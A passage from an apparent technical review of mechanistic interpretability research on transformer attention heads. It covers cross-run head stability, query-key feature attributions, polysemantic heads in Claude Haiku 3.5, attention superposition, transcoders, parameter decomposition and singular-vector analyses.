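Identifying a head's role is more useful if heads in other models play the same role. Matching heads across models by number is pointless, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change what the layer computes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists other ways in which heads in two models can correspond. The heads can do the same thing, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar heads, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

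Trott compared the timing and depth of previous-token heads across training runs of Pythia, a family of open models, using nine runs at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Among runs of the same size, the curves of previous-token attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99. Depth varied much more, and in the smallest model the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where heads attend, so heads with similar attention patterns might still serve different purposes.

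Previous-token heads are among the simplest attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied all heads, not just these, in 26 small architectures, training each up to 50 times from different random starts. For every head in one run, they searched the same layer of another run for the head with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. Attention patterns suit this comparison because they don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head, but they don't show what the head copies.

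In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Deeper models had a larger dip. Part of the dip may come from the method, since the heads in early and late layers also resemble one another more, which makes a good match easier to find. In later layers, removing unstable heads tended to hurt the model more than removing stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

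The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the stream, which ignores rotations, so the size of this difference is hard to interpret. The difference still suggests that networks can divide similar work among their heads in different ways. The division also depends on the optimiser. With AdamW, heads in the deeper models matched much better across runs, and the models' predictions were about equally good.

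Researchers have found some of the more complicated roles in other model families. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) used only the weights, with no prompts, to measure how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, they found strong overlaps between previous-token heads and induction heads, and between an S-inhibition head and name movers. This supports Wang and colleagues' account, although Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced one of its three duplicate-token heads because another head scored higher. They also report that the measure works for heads with indirect-object roles in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which have different architectures.

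Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found heads that GPT-2 small reuses to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of four heads from the circuit lowered performance by more than a quarter on all three kinds of sequence. One of the four heads links neighbouring members of a sequence. In a test where the months were in order and the numerals were not, it attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Lan and colleagues think that such heads find the sequence and pass on its last member, while a feed-forward sublayer does most of the computation that produces the next one. They found a similar circuit in Llama-2-7B, a much larger model.

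### Attributing attention to pairs of features

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use query-key attributions to study why. Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction stands for a feature, which researchers label from the texts that activate it.

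Write the stream at the query position as Σ a_f u_f and at the key position as Σ b_g u_g, where u_f and u_g are feature directions and a_f and b_g say how active the features are. Leaving out the constant 1/√dₕ, the head's score becomes

Σ a_f b_g · u_fᵀ(QᵀK)u_g,

with one term for each pair of features. (There are also terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.) If two features have activations 2 and 3, and the QK circuit links their directions with strength 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The largest terms suggest an explanation for the score. They depend only on the product QᵀK, so the arbitrary coordinates inside a head don't affect them.

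Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that in the heads that copy "Sally", the query matches names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names on the key side of a set of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

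The heads that carried information from "Aunt" to the first "Sally" acted as previous-token heads, but the largest terms in their attention scores paired a "first name" feature with a "title before a name" feature. Their attention therefore depended partly on content. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

In the text "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", one pair of features linked "Mary" to "token after Mary", and another linked names of aunts to names of aunts. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak, so a QK circuit can make several separate comparisons at once.

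The method explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on how each score compares with the others in the softmax. A head may attend to one token mainly because every other token scored worse, and an analyst has to look for such cases by hand. Rotary position encoding also affects attention, and its influence isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues also warn that they name each head for its role on the prompt being studied, and don't expect that to be its only role on broader text.

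### Four heads on ordinary text

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) followed up this warning with a tool for examining a head over a large and varied collection of text. The tool shows the passages where the head attends most strongly. For any pair of tokens, it computes query-key attributions, as well as OV-circuit attributions that link features at the attended token to features the head writes. The team used it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

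The first is an induction head for rhyme. At "gleam", in a poem that contained no earlier "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". The largest query-key term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the OV side, a feature for "this token is a line break" led to a feature for "say a line break", so the matching was fuzzy but the copying was literal. Olsson and colleagues had expected loose matching to come with loose copying in cases such as translation, and this confirms half of their proposal. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of different lists.

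Earlier work had identified one head that measures the width of a line by attending from each line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head does this and two other things. When the tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" to "1". It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they examined. When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions of greatest variation, these also fell into three separate clusters.

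They then inserted different years into a fixed prompt. The head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, although the tokeniser splits 1987 the same way. Browsing text had uncovered this behaviour and others that the line-width task missed, but neither the patterns nor the attributions had revealed the cutoff.

The third head was known for answering multiple-choice questions. On these, it matches "about to give an answer" on the query side with "correct answer" on the key side, and copies the answer's label. Its strongest examples in ordinary text included classifying the sentiment of a text and tracking who speaks in a dialogue, but no multiple-choice questions. In each example, the head found content that the model had already marked as relevant and copied it. Its activations formed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

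Luger and colleagues considered whether this is one behaviour or many that follow the same template. Different examples activated entirely different features. However, when they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix, the features closest to it also marked relevant content of some kind, even though they were nearly perpendicular to it in the residual stream. By contrast, the nearest neighbours of a year feature in the line-width head were all about years. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on angles between keys, and Yao and colleagues showed that these angles depend on how the weights happen to be written. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

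The last head attends between places and people, but seemed to suppress attention between those that belong together. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences written to test it, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country when one of them does not. In 98% of cases, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They then compared each country's query with the keys of various cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine was −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the stream, before the query and key matrices acted, a country and its own cities had a mean cosine of +0.17. So the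 head's query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one, which reduces the country's attention to its own cities. The sizes of the query-key cosines depend on the coordinates inside the head, but their signs don't, because every permitted change of coordinates leaves the product of a query and a key the same.

The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". The attributions traced this to a feature for Zambia that was active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambian features at "a". This is key composition, as in an induction head. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention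 was 0.27. The tokens alone could not have explained this case, and the account still doesn't fit many other examples of the head's attention.

A label from a narrow task can be wrong in several ways. "Line width" leaves out two unrelated behaviours, "answer selection" describes a special case of something broader, and "same-set suppression" is accurate on controlled sentences but covers only part of what the head does with places. Luger and colleagues say that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their examples support this, but they picked heads that looked interesting, so the examples don't show how common each problem is.

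### How a head can be polysemantic without superposition

The line-width head is polysemantic in the same sense as a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity implies superposition in a neuron, but Luger and colleagues argue that it does not in a head.

Suppose a neuron fires on both years and line breaks. Its contribution to the stream is its activation times a fixed column of W₂, so it adds the same direction in both cases. A later sublayer can't distinguish the two cases using this neuron alone. It has to combine the neuron with others that fire on years but not line breaks, or the reverse. The network then represents each feature with a set of neurons, and these sets overlap, which is superposition.

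A head doesn't have this limitation because its output has many dimensions. Suppose a head has two value coordinates, where the token "1" has the value (1, 0) and a line break has the value (0, 1). At "776", the head attends to "1" and outputs (1, 0). At a line break, it attends to the previous line break and outputs (0, 1). The matrix O can map these outputs to perpendicular directions in the stream. A later sublayer that reads the first direction then gets a nonzero signal for years and zero for line breaks, so it can distinguish them without using another head.

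The QK circuit also has enough dimensions to match "776" with "1" and one line break with another while keeping the cross terms small, much as the heads in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example kept their two comparisons separate. But the number of dimensions is limited, and if a head has more behaviours than directions, their outputs must overlap. A behaviour may also be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head involves superposition.

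An analyst also can't infer how many behaviours a head has from the number of directions it uses. The line-width head may need only a few directions for its three behaviours. The answer-selection head may have a single behaviour that needs many directions, because it has to match and copy many kinds of content. Dividing that head into one-dimensional pieces could make it harder to understand.

Luger and colleagues suggest testing the line-width head directly by finding weights for three new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether their outputs add up to the original's. At a token where its behaviour doesn't apply, each new head would still have to attend somewhere because of its softmax, and what it copied from there would have to be close to zero or cancel out.

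## Attention computations spread over several heads

Splitting the line-width head into three simpler heads would fully explain its behaviours only if no other head contributes to them. If other heads contribute, an analyst has to find them all and add up their outputs. In the extreme case, called attention superposition, a sublayer implements more attention behaviours than it has heads. The heads then share behaviours, so single heads don't show them cleanly.

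### Three rules in two heads

The simplest examples use skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Take three rules that start with the same token:

- A … B → X
- A … C → Y
- A … D → Z

*Gated Attention Blocks* describes how two heads can handle all three rules, with one rule in each head and the third split between them. The more obvious solution uses one head per rule, because a head that attends fully to A copies the same thing from it in all three cases, as with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

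The numbers below are made up for illustration. Head 1 attends to A from B and D, and head 2 attends to A from C and D. Otherwise, each head attends to a token it copies nothing from.

| Current token | Head 1 adds to the scores of X, Y, Z | Head 2 adds | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2, −2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 | X |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 | Y |
| D | 2, −2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | Z |

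At D, head 1 alone would predict X and head 2 alone would predict Y. When both are active, their effects on X and Y cancel and their effects on Z add up, so removing either head makes the prediction after D wrong. An analyst who read the two OV circuits separately would find a rule for X and a rule for Y, and would probably dismiss the small boosts to Z as noise.

The researchers also trained a one-layer model with four heads on five such rules. They counted a head as implementing a rule if the model still predicted correctly when they set any combination of the other heads to zero. By this test, four of the rules were each implemented by a single head, while the fifth depended on all four heads. They then trained an eight-head replacement to reproduce the sublayer's output, with a penalty whenever several heads moved information between the same two positions. In the replacement, each rule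 had its own head. But the trained four-head model did not seem to follow the scheme in the table exactly, and the researchers didn't work out what it did instead.

### Counting behaviours

The claim that two heads hold three behaviours depends on counting each skip-trigram as one behaviour. Anthropic had proposed the skip-trigram task as an example of superposition before understanding how its model solved it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) then reported that two heads are enough for a large number of rules that start with the same token:

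1. One head always attends to the current token and predicts as if A had come earlier. It raises X after B, Y after C and Z after D.
2. The other head attends to A if the text contains it, and copies nothing from it. If there is no A, this head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head wrote.

If A is present, the first head's prediction is unchanged. If A is absent, the two heads' outputs cancel and the model assigns every token the same probability.

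Described this way, the sublayer has two behaviours and two heads, and adding a hundred more rules would not require a third head. Trained models divided the rules between the heads instead of separating the two jobs this neatly. Still, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. A mismatch between heads and an analyst's list of behaviours may only mean that the list is wrong.

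A later toy model avoids the problem by fixing the behaviours in advance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) creates five artificial heads with random attention patterns and random OV circuits, then trains a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output after a ReLU. For each artificial head k, the model learns a pair of numbers mₖ that determines how much of that head's pattern and OV circuit goes into each of the two real heads.

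Multiplying this out shows where the interference comes from. The pattern of artificial head k moves the content of artificial head l with strength mₖ·mₗ. Ideally, this strength would be 1 when k and l are the same and 0 otherwise, but no more than two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. "Toy Models of Superposition" includes the same situation, in which five features squeezed into two dimensions formed the corners of a regular pentagon. Anthropic found that the geometry of the five pairs strongly resembled the geometry in that paper.

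The superposition tended to disappear when the OV circuits were dense (most of their entries were nonzero). A more serious limitation is that the model receives the five attention patterns as input and only has to blend them, whereas a real head would have to produce the blended pattern with its own QK circuit and softmax.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies softmax attention trained to solve several regression problems from examples in its input. Each head computes its own attention pattern. With enough heads, each problem got its own pair, one head with positive weights and one with negative weights. With too few heads for separate pairs, some heads served several problems. For two problems and three heads, all three heads contributed to both problems, and one was negative for the first and positive for the second. The sublayer still performed nearly as well as it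 did with separate pairs. The task fixes the number of problems, so the sharing doesn't depend on how an analyst counts them.

### Transcoders that can use several heads

None of these models processes natural language. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for attention computations spread over several heads in a real language model. In *Progress on Attention*, they first trained a wide layer with many simple heads to imitate an existing attention sublayer. Some of the new heads implemented single skip-trigrams or induction, but the results remained messy, which the team blamed mostly on the training set-up.

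They had more success with multi-token transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce what a sublayer computes, using a few active features at a time from a large dictionary. The multi-token version also moves features between positions:

1. An encoder reads the stream at each position j and computes the activation s_f(j) of every feature f.
2. Each feature gets its own attention pattern P_f = Σₕ λ_fh Aₕ, where Aₕ is the pattern that head h of the original model produced on the same text. The weights λ_fh, called the feature's head loadings, are learned and stay the same for all texts. (The sum can also include a pattern in which every position attends only to itself.)
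3. At position i, the feature adds its output direction d_f, multiplied by Σⱼ P_f(i, j) s_f(j).

The loadings show which heads move each feature. The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer transformer, and many features had attention patterns that made sense. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads. Features with nearly identical loadings often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters or tracking the position in a sentence. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do because softmax weights are never negative.

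As a control, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed 2–4 times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The team took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

However, a simpler explanation for the larger number of features is that a feature that uses k heads becomes k single-head features. Suppose a feature uses head 1 with loading 0.7 and head 2 with loading 0.3. Since step 3 is linear, two single-head features with the same encoder can replace it exactly, one with output direction 0.7d and the other with 0.3d. We should therefore expect an increase of roughly 2–4 times if a typical active feature uses two to four heads. Heads would then often carry the same content in parallel, but there could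 still be fewer behaviours than heads.

The worse attention patterns are harder to explain this way. If every head that moves a feature attended to the right tokens on its own, restricting the feature to one head shouldn't make it attend to unrelated tokens. Combining heads seems to cancel attention that doesn't fit the feature, much as adding two heads cancelled X and Y in the table. But this evidence comes from inspecting features by eye, and the team asks readers to treat all of these results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

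They also tested whether one can choose the features first and then find which heads move them. They trained a standard sparse autoencoder, without regard to attention, and let a single head move each of its features. Many of the resulting features attended very broadly or were polysemantic, and were harder to interpret than those of either transcoder. This suggests that analysts should study together what a behaviour moves and where it moves it.

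Since these transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, they can't explain why the model attends where it does. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) instead uses a replacement sublayer that learns new QK circuits. About 25% of the units it learned correspond to several of the original heads, which suggests that spreading a unit over several heads is common but not typical. The researchers ask why units such as induction heads mostly occupy one head while others are spread over several.

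*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied small models trained to learn from examples in their input. Heads in the second layer gave only about 0.8 of their attention to the correct token, even late in training. When the researchers sharpened the softmax of one head and left the others active, the model often got worse, although sharper attention ought to help if a head only served to find the correct token. They see this as preliminary evidence that the heads depend on one another and that the remaining 0.2 is useful to the model.

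### Independent factors in shared heads

Nobody knows the true list of a language model's behaviours. If a head's attention pattern makes no sense, the head might be polysemantic or part of a group, or the analyst may have divided up the computation the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) removed this uncertainty by training transformers on sequences from a process defined by the researchers.

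When several hidden factors develop independently and together produce the tokens, a model predicting the next token has to keep an estimate of each factor and update it as new tokens arrive. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that each factor gets its own subspace of activation space, perpendicular to the others. The paper tests this by measuring how much the subspaces overlap and whether their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together.

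The ICML study found that factors that are clearly separate in the stream need not have separate heads, because the task determines only the total update to each factor's subspace. If one head contributes less and another contributes correspondingly more, the prediction stays the same.

Suppose that two earlier tokens matter. To update factor 1, the model should weight them 0.6 and 0.4, and to update factor 2, it should weight them 0.5 and 0.5. Two heads could attend with exactly these weights, one for each factor. But the model could also use heads with the patterns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6):

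- For factor 1, it adds half of what each head reads, which gives (0.4 + 0.2, 0.1 + 0.3) = (0.6, 0.4).
- For factor 2, it adds a quarter of what the first head reads and three quarters of what the second reads, which gives (0.2 + 0.3, 0.05 + 0.45) = (0.5, 0.5).

The predictions are equally good in both cases. In the second case, though, both heads serve both factors, and neither head's pattern matches the update for either factor.

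The earlier theorem about heads with different QK circuits doesn't rule this out, because training only requires the right result on inputs that occur in the task. The same freedom may help explain why Bali and colleagues found that heads varied more between training runs than the residual stream did.

The study found that a head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or a head may contribute to several factors at once. The outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generates the sequences. The spectrum is a set of eigenvalues that describe how the influence of earlier tokens changes with distance. For example, if a factor tends to flip back and forth between two states, the evidence from earlier tokens should change sign with every step back. One head with positive attention weights and a fixed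 OV circuit can't produce these alternating signs, but two heads whose OV circuits have opposite signs can.

The researchers define effective subspace attention to show the computation when the heads are shared. It combines the heads' attention patterns with how strongly each OV circuit routes information into a given subspace. In the example, it would assign factor 1 the weights 0.6 and 0.4 under either arrangement. They report that it recovers the computation that theory predicts even when individual patterns are unreadable. Applying it to a language model would require knowing which subspaces to look at, which the theory of the task no longer provides.

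### Decomposing the weights of a whole sublayer

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weights instead of from heads. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes every weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. Each subcomponent reads a single direction v of its input and writes a single direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

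Many sums of this kind give the same matrix, so VPD looks for one in which the model needs few subcomponents at a time. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token. VPD then partly or fully removes those estimated to be unnecessary and penalises any change in the model's output. It chooses some removals at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. It also penalises having many necessary subcomponents, particularly ones needed often.

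In VPD, removing any combination of the unnecessary subcomponents must leave the model's output nearly unchanged. If two subcomponents always cancel each other, removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the output, so both count as necessary. This makes VPD less likely to produce convenient parts that the model doesn't use.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. When they kept only the subcomponents above an importance threshold, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached that level after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of a search for harmful removals but failed badly after 160. It is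 therefore a rather rough approximation by this measure.

A subcomponent can span several heads because the query matrices of all six heads form one large matrix when stacked. It reads one direction of the stream and can write into the queries of every head. The same holds for keys. Leaving out scaling, the attention score in head h is a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent c′:

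(xᵢ·v_c) (u_cʰ · R(Δ)u_c′ʰ) (v_c′·xⱼ)

The first and last factors measure how active the two subcomponents are at the query and key positions. The middle factor measures how strongly they interact in head h at distance Δ, where R(Δ) is the rotation from the position encoding.

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at layer 1, the second of the four layers, where 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents were in use. None of these was confined to a single head. They call this weak evidence that the heads share computations. One reason for caution is that VPD does not penalise a subcomponent for spanning heads, so if two heads read the same direction of the stream for unrelated purposes, one subcomponent can cover both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore examined three behaviours in detail.

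Attention to the previous token is one computation spread over several heads. Head 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each important on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances in many of the heads. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, whereas removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

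Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the heads all copy the same information, perhaps as protection against noise, by comparing the OV circuits of every head except head 4, which takes little part in the behaviour. For pairs of heads, they measured the overlap between the directions the heads read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. This overlap was about the same as for random matrices or slightly lower, while the overlap between the directions the heads write to was about the same as for random ones or slightly higher.

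The heads seem to attend to the same places but read mostly different information there, although the authors describe the evidence as weak. This could be useful because the residual stream has 768 dimensions and one head can read only 128 of them, while five heads can read up to 640. Heads with identical attention patterns are equivalent to one wider head, so we could think of these heads as a single previous-token head that is wider than the architecture allows one head to be.

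The second behaviour is attention to syntax boundaries. It uses the same query subcomponent with a different key subcomponent, which is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". The two subcomponents interact most strongly at longer distances, but the range varies by head. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 attends to much earlier ones. Head 1 mainly makes boundary tokens attend more to themselves. It contributes to both behaviours, so it is polysemantic as well as part of a group. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that attending to boundaries helps the model close brackets and keep track of lists and quotations.

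The last behaviour detects phrases such as "there is a problem" and "it is unusual". A query subcomponent for linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", interacts with two key subcomponents. One is for "it", and the other is mainly for "there" but also responds to "here" and "it". The query subcomponent is active on most linking verbs, including the one in "she is", but it usually matters only if one of the matching words came earlier. The detector is crude and sometimes attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

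This behaviour is much more concentrated than the other two. The interaction with "it" is strongest in head 3, weak in head 5 and almost absent elsewhere. Since VPD can attribute a behaviour mostly to one head, the spread of the other two is less likely to be only a product of the method.

### Shared work and hidden behaviours

A month after the VPD paper, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention behaviours are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. The results on previous-token attention do not contradict this, partly because Goodfire's model is tiny compared with Claude Haiku 3.5. Luger and colleagues are also looking for something more specific, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one views several heads together.

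They give the line-breaking heads as an example that does not qualify, because each head makes sense by itself even though the heads jointly implement a complicated behaviour. The same is true of the name movers in GPT-2 small. Previous-token attention in Goodfire's model doesn't qualify either, because it is already visible in the average attention patterns of the separate heads.

With similar care, Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that spread computations across a smaller number of heads, and say that this might not happen in general. The two papers are therefore compatible. VPD found heads that divide a job between them, while Luger and colleagues have not yet found a behaviour that no single head shows.

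Counting subcomponents can't show that a computation is spread over several heads. Layer 1 uses 15 query subcomponents and has only six heads, but each head has 128 query dimensions and could keep several behaviours separate without any overlap. A convincing case would look more like the rule for Z, where each head alone points to a wrong answer and only the sum is right. Single-head transcoders have worse features, and sharpening one head's attention does harm. Both are signs of such interactions, but nobody has yet traced one through the individual heads of a large model.

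Such cases would also be easy to miss. Luger and colleagues suggest that a behaviour could be hidden in the weak activations of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when strongly active. They compare this to an earlier result in which dictionary learning found a feature for Hebrew text. If an analyst only looks at the passages where each head attends most strongly, every head will seem to have a separate function, and the analyst will see no sign of the behaviour they share.

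## Units smaller than a head

If several heads share a behaviour, each implements only part of it, so the parts must be smaller than a head. The three behaviours of the line-width head also look like separate parts of one head. But the architecture provides no axes along which to divide a head, because any invertible change M of its query-key coordinates, or N of its value coordinates, leaves its output unchanged. A meaningful division therefore has to use quantities that M and N don't affect.

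### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms. For the QK circuit, this gives QᵀK = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where the uₖ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the vₖ, and the positive numbers σₖ are the singular values. Apart from the constant 1/√dₕ, each term adds σₖ(xᵢ·uₖ)(vₖ·xⱼ) to the score, so it compares one direction at the query position with one direction at the key position.

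Since M and N don't change the products QᵀK and OV, they don't change these terms either. For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and K is the identity. If M adds the second query coordinate to the first, the rows of Q become (3, 3) and (1, 2), and those of K become (1, 0) and (−1, 1). With either set of weights, the product QᵀK has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its singular values are 3 and 1, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

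These directions are well defined unless two singular values are equal, but they need not correspond to features. Suppose a head matches two features, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), each with itself and equally strongly. The features are 45 degrees apart, but singular vectors must be perpendicular. The first singular vector lies halfway between the features, 22.5 degrees from each, and the second is close to neither.

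### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when a head's singular vectors match features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, where the features are directly observable. Each token is a sum of features. The model must recover the features and reproduce a target attention pattern, in which the head attends when the query token contains one chosen feature and the key token contains another.

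With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one chosen pair, the first pair of singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features, which also became perpendicular to all the others. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, all 40 chosen features lined up with singular vectors, and pairs with stronger targets had larger singular values. During training, the singular vectors tended to move first and the features followed. Unlike the fixed features in the 45-degree example above, features in the toy model can move apart until they line up with the head's singular vectors.

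Franco and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if these conditions nearly hold. When a head had five dimensions, too few for its six to ten pairs, the stronger pairs kept one singular vector each, but the weakest all shared the last one, so the head could confuse them.

Nobody can observe the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors match features and a head attends to a token because of a few features, then a few terms of the decomposition should account for the head's preference for that token. They measured this preference as the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. They used an indirect-object prompt and 12 heads of Pythia-160M that earlier work had placed in the circuit for that task. By the end of training,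 one to four terms were typically enough. The number was also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 small. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors in Pythia but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few terms, so low rank alone doesn't explain the result. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so an analyst who keeps only the top singular values may discard the terms that contribute most.

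The count of one to four is probably too low. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and terms can be negative. If the terms are 10, 6 and −8, the total is 8, and the first term reaches it alone even though the other two are almost as large in magnitude. Pythia also uses rotary position encoding, so QᵀK alone doesn't determine its scores. The paper doesn't discuss this. A few large terms show that a head uses few directions on a prompt, but not that each direction is a feature. Franco and colleagues note that some singular vectors might instead follow directions that are common among features.

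### Removing directions from heads and feed-forward layers

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested whether a model needs most of its singular directions for a task. They decomposed the QK and OV circuits of every head in GPT-2 small, and the two matrices of every feed-forward sublayer. They gave each direction a learned weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights towards 0 while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. A weight of 0 removed a direction from the QK circuits. In the OV and feed-forward matrices, it replaced the direction's signal with the signal from a similar prompt that had a different answer.

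The three tasks were finding the indirect object, choosing a number larger than an earlier one, and choosing the right pronoun for a name. KL divergence measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the original's, and is 0 when the two are identical.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
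| Greater than | 95% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of pruning on the last two tasks as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33. The greater-than task can have several correct answers, so some mismatches may be harmless.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined head 9.6, one of the name movers in the indirect-object circuit. Its first singular direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to later ones, and the same pattern appears in other heads whatever the task. The seventh direction separates names (3.52 on average) from action words such as "went" (−4.44). The 28th also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. They conclude that the head performs several independent computations. But perpendicular directions can be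 active at the same time, and two of these three respond to names, so those two might be parts of one computation that the decomposition has split.

The feed-forward results need more caution. Within a head, each QK term adds separately to the score, and each OV term adds separately to the output. In a feed-forward sublayer, the architecture singles out individual neurons by applying the activation function to each neuron's total. A singular direction of W₁ spreads over many neurons, so its effect depends on which other directions are active.

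Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume singular directions are meaningful, that their masks can rescale these directions but not adjust them, and that they haven't established what each direction causes. They tested one small model.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

A decomposition into singular vectors gives at most dₕ directions per circuit and forces them to be perpendicular, while a learned dictionary has neither restriction. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the results r₁, r₂, … from all heads in a sublayer, stacked into one vector. They did this instead of training a separate autoencoder for each head because several heads may write a feature together.

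In GPT-2 small, an average of 3 to 21 features were active, depending on the layer. Replacing a sublayer's output with the reconstruction avoided 76–99% of the increase in loss caused by removing that output. The researchers could interpret 80% of a small sample of features. Many features were about context, such as "this sentence is a question" or "this text is about pets". Hundreds were about induction, each for one token, such as "'board' is next by induction".

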